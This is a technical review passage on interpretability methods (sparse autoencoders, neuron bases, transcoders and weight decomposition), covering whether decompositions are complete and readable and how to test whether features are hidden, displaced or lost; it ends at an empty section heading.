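If a model had one true list of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same data should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared. For a smaller one on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs of the smaller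 one, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. So any single dictionary misses readable latents that another run would find.

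Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser test, which compares only decoder directions and lets several latents share a match. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and responded mostly to punctuation and fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did far less damage to the model's predictions.

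The individual unstable latents did not recur across runs, but the space they covered did. The main directions from one run described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often have different axes for the same space. This is plausible, but the space's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, and two spaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance.

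Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain the disagreement between runs, since latents can tile a circle from any starting point. But this explanation doesn't work for simple circles. If two runs each put seven evenly spaced latents on the circle, half a step apart, every latent has a partner with a similarity of 0.90 and counts as shared. Even with four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane has a similarity of at least 0.7 to one of them. The explanation requires shapes with many more dimensions, or latents that point partly out of the plane. In a toy model by Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 of 100 features lay in a common plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. The latents for the 20 were probably mixed with other directions.

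Sparsity pressure does not explain the disagreement well. In both studies, allowing more latents to be active made TopK runs agree less. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80. Autoencoders trained on activations from an untrained GPT-2, a useful control, had few stable latents, but a language model could still write high-scoring explanations for them. Agreement between runs therefore provides information that good labels do not.

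### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the original picture. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the combinations are varied enough. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active directions, and that any dictionary with a shorter list needs at least 2K active directions. They also prove that dictionaries of increasing size recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. Two dictionaries could therefore differ because each has recovered only part of the same list.

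The tests used two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a 4,000-feature dictionary had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method, mostly found no shared components. Some general features disappeared as dictionaries grew but reappeared in the largest one.

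This is good evidence that much of what autoencoders find is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence for the theory's assumption that features are single directions, because a direction on the weekday circle would also have a close neighbour in every larger dictionary. The theory also does not explain the 30% that did not persist. A model could easily have many atomic features and some curved ones.

### Is there a second kind of information?

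Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a layer stores both which concepts are present and how they combine, in the same space, and that sparse codes miss the second kind of information. For example, "surprise" combined with "birthday" gives joy, but combined with "diagnosis" it gives anxiety.

To look for this, Claflin trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and a second network to predict the reconstruction error from the code. The second network added a weighted sum of the latents to terms built from products of latents, which can respond to combinations. Together they reduced the error by 23%. But the weighted sum supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. A weighted sum of latents, Lz, is nothing new for an autoencoder, since the decoder can absorb it:

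x̂ + Lz = (W₂ + L)z + b

A better decoder would therefore give most of the gain. There was also a lot of room for improvement, because Claflin kept only the 250 most active latents of an autoencoder trained with 1,024 for the comparison. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the error fell by 41%. The excess change in the model's predictions fell by 50.9% with the weighted sum alone and by 51.9% with the products added.

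The evidence from behaviour is thin too. Claflin decomposed the second network's activity into 7,500 further latents, chose the one that responded most to a set of formal and emotional texts, and fixed its activity at different levels. The effects on formal and emotional words were not simply additive (p = 0.027). But this result comes from one selected latent in one model, and about one in 37 latents with no real effect would reach that level by chance. The latent's meaning is also unknown, since the texts that most activate such latents feature words like "that" and closing brackets. Claflin accepts that some apparent combinations may be ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn.

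A more basic difficulty is that the second network takes only the code as input, so whatever it predicts correctly was already in the code. At most, the experiment shows that adding up fixed directions is the wrong way to decode some of that information. That would be a mismatch of shape, which these figures suggest is small.

### Wrong shape or too much sparsity?

Both problems leave a feature split across latents or in the reconstruction error, so we can't distinguish them using a single dictionary. One way to distinguish them is to allow more active latents. A straight feature that was left out only because of the sparsity limit should then get its own latent, while a curved one should stay split. In toy data, Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders captured curves best with about four active latents and did worse with fewer or more. In Llama, autoencoders with 64, 128 and 256 active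 latents all showed dilution. All three settings may have allowed too many active latents, but allowing fewer would also make the autoencoder drop other features.

How the error falls as the dictionary grows is another clue to the features' shape. Doubling the number of latents that tile a circle cuts the error to about a quarter without adding any new concept. If the features are separate and straight, each new latent removes all of one feature's error without affecting the others.

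The most direct evidence is that the model uses the space between latents. Its representation of "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday, which we would have no reason to expect if the weekdays were seven separate features that sparsity had kept apart. Researchers could test other suspected curves in the same way, by moving an activation to a point between two latents and checking whether the model's output reflects an intermediate value.

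For dense signals, the two explanations partly overlap, because a constant signal takes up part of the limit on active latents for every input. Exempting a few latents from the limit would show how much of the problem the limit causes. If a signal still needs many latents when they don't count toward the limit, its shape is also wrong for a sparse code.

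## Can a decomposition be readable and leave nothing out?

Matryoshka, tree-structured and block dictionaries change how a sparse code divides up an activation, but they all leave a reconstruction error. If some other set of units could reproduce the activation exactly and also make sense to a person, that error would be a flaw in the tools rather than an unavoidable result of making the description readable.

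Any decomposition can be made to sum exactly by counting the error as one of its parts. It is hard to find parts that a person can read and that sum exactly without an error term.

### The neurons of an ordinary model

The neurons of an MLP layer reproduce its output exactly, and nobody has to train anything to find them. Neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed vector dᵢ, and the layer's output is

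y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

This holds for every input because it is how the model computes y, though some models also add a fixed vector. Unlike the SoLU and weight-sparse models, these models were not trained to be readable, so their neurons' readability can't come from a method that hid other features. However, the sum covers only the MLPs. The neurons do not describe what the attention heads do, and those heads also write to the residual stream.

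Researchers turned to autoencoders partly because explanations in terms of neurons seemed much longer than those in terms of autoencoder features, as they were for subject–verb agreement in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons should have used the neurons' activations instead of the coordinates of y, which have no special role.

They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and measured its faithfulness on 40 new pairs. They also tested the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their average values, which should remove the model's preference for the correct verb.

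Using activations instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating effects then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder latents. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The autoencoder circuits were no smaller, although they could include error nodes.

A small circuit can still be hard to read. In another task, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the model's answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states.

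The readable account is therefore based on 9% of the neurons in the circuit. The other 234 may be readable too, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the grammar tasks, their best method also needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to reach 80% of the model's performance.

### Does "one main job" cover weak activations?

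Older evidence suggested that most single neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons explained AlexNet, an early image model, less completely and less clearly than principal components did.

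In Cammarata's own audits of Qwen3-32B, by contrast, 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer architectures. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the share of easily interpretable neurons rose from almost none to at least 99% after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same data and model size. AlexNet is older still, so its result does not contradict this.

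But the standard has also changed. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in current use, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards the later responses as an extension of the same job. That may be the right account of how the neuron learned, but a reader who saw the label "iy" would not expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself".

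Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs and rarely found one that contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This criterion works better for weak activations. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so a label for that vector applies at any strength, as long as one keeps track of the sign. But a label for the output leaves out what caused it. For the neuron that adds "John", the automatic description of its inputs does not mention the name.

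Labels for inputs depend much more on activation strength. Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job changes when weaker activations are included, though the additional inputs are mostly related. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. For strong activations alone, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, in small samples. So "one main job" covers weak activations only if the job is defined more loosely as the activation weakens.

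Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also found that descriptions fit a neuron best when it is strongly active, which is when the model depends on it most.

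The descriptions are good but incomplete even there. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test. Simulated activations, used in place of the real ones, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The figure of 92.2% also excludes a group of neurons that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when these neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That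 is an average of 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers, far too many to read for every token.

Neurons present a similar trade-off to autoencoders. Using every neuron's exact activation reproduces the layer's output, but people can mostly interpret only the strong activations, and dropping the weak ones causes an error. This error is easier to study than an autoencoder's because it consists of contributions from known neurons with known outputs.

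A few units may not be enough for a task, even when we know what each one represents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Probes on a few autoencoder latents had a similar shortfall. Because neurons have no reconstruction error, these results suggest that part of the problem in both cases is reading too few units.

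### A dense path beside the sparse one

Another way to shrink the error is to let something other than the readable units carry part of the signal. Researchers have done this with transcoders. The basic kind reads the input of a single MLP layer, u, and predicts that layer's output, y, from a few active latents. A skip transcoder adds a second path, a single matrix A that acts on the whole input:

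ŷ = W₂z + Au + b

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose introduced this design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and found that it lowered reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable.

The path can carry whatever part of the layer's output is a weighted sum of its input. The latents then need to supply only what a matrix cannot, such as effects that switch on above a threshold. Adding such a path to an ordinary sparse autoencoder would be pointless. Its input and target are the same vector, so the identity matrix would reproduce the target perfectly without any latents.

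A transcoder with lower error does not necessarily let people understand more of a layer's computation. Suppose a layer's input is a single number u, which is positive 90% of the time, and its output is relu(u). One transcoder could compute relu(u) directly and another could compute u + relu(−u). The two expressions are equal, so both transcoders reproduce the output exactly.

| | No dense path | With a dense path |
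|---|---|---|
| The matrix carries | Nothing | u |
| The latent carries | relu(u) | relu(−u) |
| Latent active on | 90% of inputs | 10% of inputs |
| Error | 0 | 0 |

A sparsity penalty favours the version with the dense path because that version's latent fires less often. The latent's label is equally clean, but it now describes the exceptions, and no latent represents the usual case. Scoring the latents would not reveal the change, because the scores don't cover the matrix. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in trained transcoders.

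In this case the unread information has moved into the dense path, where it is more accessible than in an error node. The path applies the same matrix A to every token, so anyone who knows the direction of an earlier latent can multiply it by A and see what the path passes on. A person has to supply that direction, because the matrix has no labelled parts. Real skip transcoders also still have some error, so even the latents and the path together are incomplete.

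### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features would not make a model readable. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, and point out that features interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. In the earlier example of three arrows in two dimensions, if one unit writes along the first arrow and another reads along the second, the weight between them is −0.5. If the two features never occur together, someone reading the weights would see a connection that the model never uses.

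Parameter decomposition tries to find the connections that the model does use. It splits each weight matrix W into simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here v is the direction a part reads, u is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the parts miss. A matrix that turns features A and B into different signals has two such parts if the features lie on perpendicular directions. On an input with A but not B, the part for B outputs zero, so deleting it doesn't change the matrix's output.

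Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to all of a language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. In their method, VPD, a second network estimates how important each part is for each token, and training pushes these estimates down. Weakening or removing any combination of the unimportant parts should leave the model's predictions unchanged. VPD searches for the combinations that change the predictions most and trains against them.

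The search matters because parts that add up correctly can still be wrongly counted as unimportant. For example, two parts could contribute 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both would change nothing, so a weaker test that only removed them together would count both as unimportant. But removing only one would shift the output by 5, and because the search looks for such cases, VPD has to count both as important.

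The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of parts, all without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

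| Parts kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition. Without it, the sum is still close, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the parts tend to respond to coherent kinds of input. The same units therefore come closer to being both complete and readable than they do in an autoencoder. But using only the short list for a single token, which is what a person would read, loses most of the benefit of training. GPT-4 lost about as much when a sparse autoencoder replaced the activations of just one layer, whereas VPD replaces nearly the whole model. The models are too different for a close comparison, however.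 In the table, even a 4.8% rise in loss, from 2.71 to 2.84, corresponds to losing almost three-quarters of the training.

The supposedly unimportant parts can still affect the output. A search for the most harmful combination of them produced a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable. They also noticed that some parts seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's reading direction or against it.

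With all four MLP layers replaced at once, VPD damaged predictions less than transcoders did for a given number of active units, whichever way the units were counted. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained with the same objectives, although VPD depended less than transcoders on being tested the way it was trained.

Linsefors, a co-author, takes the results as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons, because VPD found fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the number of live parts in all its matrices combined. The argument assumes that VPD found nearly all the parts and separated them properly, and the parts with two functions are a reason to doubt this.

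Larger models are harder to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. They compared VPD with a transcoder, which also reads and writes along fixed directions, and with their own method, ASPD, which ties each part to a feature in a sparse code for the activations.

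| Model | VPD | Transcoder | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 29% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 60% | 57% |

ASPD has to match the matrix's output on real activations, but its parts no longer have to add up to the matrix or keep working when others are removed. When Cao and colleagues restored these two requirements, the effects on VPD were mixed, and the transcoder generally got worse. In these tests, the more readable parts were the ones that did not have to be complete. VPD may do better when its own developers tune it, and they had used it to decompose a whole model at once rather than a single matrix.

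ASPD also gave better control than VPD. In Qwen3-8B, removing the ASPD parts tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while VPD's parts did no better than random ones. Cao and colleagues then split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and recovered much of a well-known circuit that determines which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. Some parts were still too coarse. For example, the circuit requires a signal for the token after "John", but they found a part that responds to the token after any name.

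## Which experiments would tell hiding from loss?

No existing decomposition is both complete and easy to read, so finding out what happened to a particular feature takes an experiment. For an autoencoder on a finished model, the experiment has to find whether the feature went into the code or the error. If the method changed the model itself, the experiment needs a second model for comparison.

### Testing an autoencoder on a finished model

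A researcher could proceed in four steps:

1. Choose properties with known labels, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, before looking at any latents. Include some rare ones.
2. Train probes for each property on the activation, the code, the reconstruction and the error, and on the last two together.
3. Repeat this with autoencoders of different widths and L0.
4. Remove the property from either the reconstruction or the error, pass the sum of the two to the later layers, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Then put it back.

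The order matters because a researcher who picks properties by browsing latents will mostly pick ones that the code contains.

The probes also have to be equally powerful. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates while a code may have 65,536, so a linear probe on the code has about 28 times as many weights. One remedy is to probe the reconstruction as well, since it has as many coordinates as the activation and contains no information that the code lacks. Another is to train every probe on the same meaningless labels and check that none fits them much better than the others.

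For the fourth step, let P be the matrix that keeps only the directions carrying the property. Removing the property from the error gives

x̂ + (ε − Pε) = x − Pε

so the later layers receive the original activation without the error's share of the property. Removing it from the reconstruction gives x − Px̂, and removing it from both gives x − Px. These changes to the activation add up, but their effects on the output may not, because the later layers are nonlinear.

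The next table shows invented results for two features. Each is present in half the examples, so guessing scores 50%. The undamaged model chooses the right verb 96% of the time.

| Invented result | Feature intact in the error | Feature spread over many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 95% | 95% |
| Linear probe on the best single latent | 52% | 61% |
| Linear probe on the whole code | 54% | 94% |
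| Linear probe on the error | 94% | 56% |
| Right verb after removal from the error | 55% | 93% |
| Right verb after removal from the reconstruction | 93% | 57% |

The first feature is displaced into the error, and the model uses it from there. If the cause is a shortage of latents, allowing more of them should raise the code's score and lower the error's. The activation's score will stay at 95%. The second feature is in the code, but nobody would find it by reading the latents' labels one at a time. Feature splitting can produce this pattern.

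Researchers have run most of these steps, but in separate studies. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on activations with probes on small sets of latents, at several widths and levels of sparsity. Smith and colleagues compared activations with reconstructions. The 2025 study of subject–verb agreement trained probes on the errors, removed errors and restored latents. Because these studies tested different properties, their results do not form one complete test.

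### Testing a model trained to be readable

A researcher can train two models on the same data, one with the readable design and one without. The models should match in size, and ideally in prediction loss, because a weaker model may lack a feature just because it is weaker. The researcher then picks features that are easy to detect with a linear probe in the ordinary model, and looks for them in the readable model with both a linear probe and a small neural network.

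The experiment must also show that the readable model still uses the feature. One crude test is to take two texts that differ only in the property, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and run the model on the first while replacing its whole activation with the one from the second. This requires no assumption about how the model encodes the property.

| Invented result | Ordinary model | Readable model, feature hidden | Readable model, feature lost |
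|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95% | 60% | 51% |
| Small neural network as probe | 96% | 94% | 52% |
| Answers that change after the swap | 90% | 88% | 3% |

The sign of hiding is a wider gap between the two probes:

widening = (flexible − linear) in the readable model − (flexible − linear) in the ordinary model

For the hidden feature this is (94 − 60) − (96 − 95) = 33 percentage points. For the lost feature it is (52 − 51) − (96 − 95) = 0, because both probes fail.

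Only this comparison can establish hiding, because a feature that only a neural network can read in the readable model might be just as hard to read in an ordinary one. Nanda's checks for smuggling cannot rule this out because they cover only the SoLU model. For a finished model, the widening is always zero.

The experiment also needs a second ordinary model, trained from different random starting weights. If a researcher picks features because a linear probe scores 95% on them in one model, the average score will probably be lower in any other model, including the second ordinary one. Comparing the two ordinary models shows how much widening to expect from chance and selection.

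Suitable pairs of models already exist, such as the SoLU models and their ordinary counterparts, or the weight-sparse and ordinary models trained on the same stories. But the studies that used them counted readable neurons or weights.

Each of the four patterns leaves at least one other explanation open:

| Pattern | Verdict | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact in the error, missing from the code | Displaced | The probe reads a different property that usually accompanies the chosen one |
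| In the whole code, but in no single latent | Neither lost nor hidden, but the labels miss it | The probe has so many inputs that almost any dictionary would do |
| In the readable model, only a flexible probe finds it, and the model still uses it | Hidden | The probe computes the feature itself, and the model computes it in a later layer |
| No probe finds it anywhere in the readable model | Lost | It has moved to another layer or token, or needs a stronger probe |

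If no probe finds a feature anywhere in a fully trained model, then as far as anyone can tell, the model did not represent the feature at the autoencoder's layer, so the autoencoder could not have lost it.

### Probes on meaningless labels

The flexible probe is the weakest part of the test for hiding, because it may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from its input. Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can only memorise the tags, because they follow no rule.

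| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the three probes look equally good. But the large network learned nonsense tags almost as well, so its score on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. A very small network was just as accurate and much more selective, so it is a better choice for the flexible probe. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

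Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. A readable model and its twin could differ in the same way, so a fair test should also train probes on the meaningless labels for both models.

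These controls also have flaws. Pimentel and colleagues object that a word's random tag never depends on context, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. They argue that the best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so accuracy on the control reflects the representation as well as the probe.

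Shuffling the real labels imitates the real task more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that separate successful from unsuccessful hidden states. It shuffled labels only among states at the same position in the text, so a probe could not beat its shuffled version just by learning which positions usually succeed. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

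### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good labels on latents show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting models, which had learned nothing. A language model then described each latent and used the description to judge which tokens activated it.

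In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when every token received a fresh random vector, so the test can produce low scores. The random networks most likely scored well because they still preserve which token they received, and a latent for one token is easy to describe. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the model computes anything with the latent, and the variety of tokens is somewhat better evidence.

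The hiding experiment should include an untrained copy of each model. If a probe detects a property equally well in the untrained copy, its success on the trained model may reflect only the input text.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. One version froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. Another froze the encoder's directions at random values, so that random weights largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The results are for Gemma 2 2B, with JumpReLU autoencoders in the first row and BatchTopK in the others. Causal editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

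| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 58% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The best single latent scores about as well with random directions as with learned ones. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any common concept by chance. Training clearly helps on the other two measures.

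The paper's stronger headline result is that randomised autoencoders match trained ones on all the usual measures. This result relies on a third version, in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance and sometimes beat the trained autoencoder at editing. But a direction can still learn a good deal within that limit. One that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6.

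Random dictionaries do much worse on harder tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used codes to match corresponding items in, for example, formal mathematics. A trained autoencoder did significantly better than a random encoder of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random codes also did worse than the plain activations in every task. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, random directions left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the autoencoder, but they beat the autoencoder on some measures of how selectively features respond to medical contexts.

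A dictionary can also do well without any training of its own. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one for Gemma 3 4B directly from the weights that turn the model's final activations into predictions. Probes on a few of its features kept 92–100% of the above-chance accuracy of probes on a trained autoencoder. So finding a property with a probe on a few latents shows that the code contains the property, but not that the autoencoder learned a feature for it.

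### Data with known features

Artificial activations with known features let researchers check directly which features an autoencoder recovers. The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with about 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

| How common the features were | Autoencoder | Variance explained | True features recovered |
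|---|---|---|---|
| Some much more than others | TopK | 71% | 43% |
| Some much more than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 71% | 7–9% |
| All equally | BatchTopK | 67% | 0.1% |

In the last case, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them from the same data, so the task was possible. The difference between 43% and 7% would not have shown up in variance explained.

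*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic data. Its 16,384 features include hierarchies and correlations, and the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries are probably also too small. It measures how well each latent detects its closest true feature with an F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent catches every case and has no false positives. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the activations for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. The information was therefore in the activations and easy to read, but the autoencoders did not fully capture it, as also happens in language models.

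Allowing more active latents made individual latents catch more cases but also produce more false positives. So when a researcher varies L0, the score for the whole code can rise while individual latents become less reliable.

Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, these autoencoders explained even more variance and recovered the features less well. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error by exploiting overlap between features, without recovering more of them.

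Researchers can also use known features to check the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same data to check common scores for autoencoders, and included a perfect autoencoder built from the true features. One score measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to a misleading property. The perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this score. The fourth step of the procedure also judges features by removing them, so it needs to be tested on known features before anyone relies on it.

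Probing did better in Chanin's audit, but it stopped distinguishing between good autoencoders. For single features, probes on 16 latents were more than 99% accurate with almost every trained autoencoder, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A poor dictionary may still be close to a good one. In data with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK decoder as the starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. The dictionary's match with the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. From a random start, with a match of 0.30, the same method needed about 50 rounds to reach that level. A researcher could test whether such further training brings a displaced feature into the code before concluding that a sparse code cannot represent it.

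Artificial activations can validate only the test for finished models, because they come without a model to retrain. To validate the test for hiding, someone would have to plant a hidden feature in a small network. The earlier two-dimensional example shows what result to expect. When feature B moves from its own axis to A's, the share of B's variance that a linear probe explains falls from 100% to 1%, while a flexible probe still explains 100%, so the gap between them widens by 99 points. If B disappears from the network, both probes fall to 0% and the gap does not widen.

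### Networks resist clean removal

The usual way to remove a property is to delete the direction a probe uses to read it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often fails to remove the property. Suppose an activation stores the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the fact perfectly. Performance collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second, so neither outcome shows whether the model depends on the fact.

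Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found in small models that track things like how deeply brackets are nested. A newly trained probe was then as accurate as the original in every case tested. A better procedure is to delete one direction after another until no linear probe beats guessing, then compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for the random directions, which showed that most of the models' accuracy on the task depended on features that had seemed unimportant.

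Testing at a single layer can also be misleading, because the probe worked best several layers after the one where deleting its direction did the most damage. The procedure erases only what a linear probe can find, and Jiang leaves the removal of nonlinearly encoded features as an open problem. Hidden features are encoded nonlinearly, so the test for hiding swaps whole activations.

Even a complete removal may have little visible effect, because later parts of a network can make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this after removing whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. In its illustration, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3.

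The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the final LayerNorm. Removing a component tends to shorten the vector LayerNorm receives, and LayerNorm then amplifies everything left.

A large effect is therefore stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than a small effect is that it doesn't. Researchers can hold the later components at their original values to measure what the feature contributes directly. They can also replace the feature's value with its value from another text, because setting components to zero can change the vector's length much more. A readable model and its twin may compensate for the removal to different degrees, so a difference in their behaviour afterwards does not show how much each relies on the feature.

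### Could the probe have built the feature itself?

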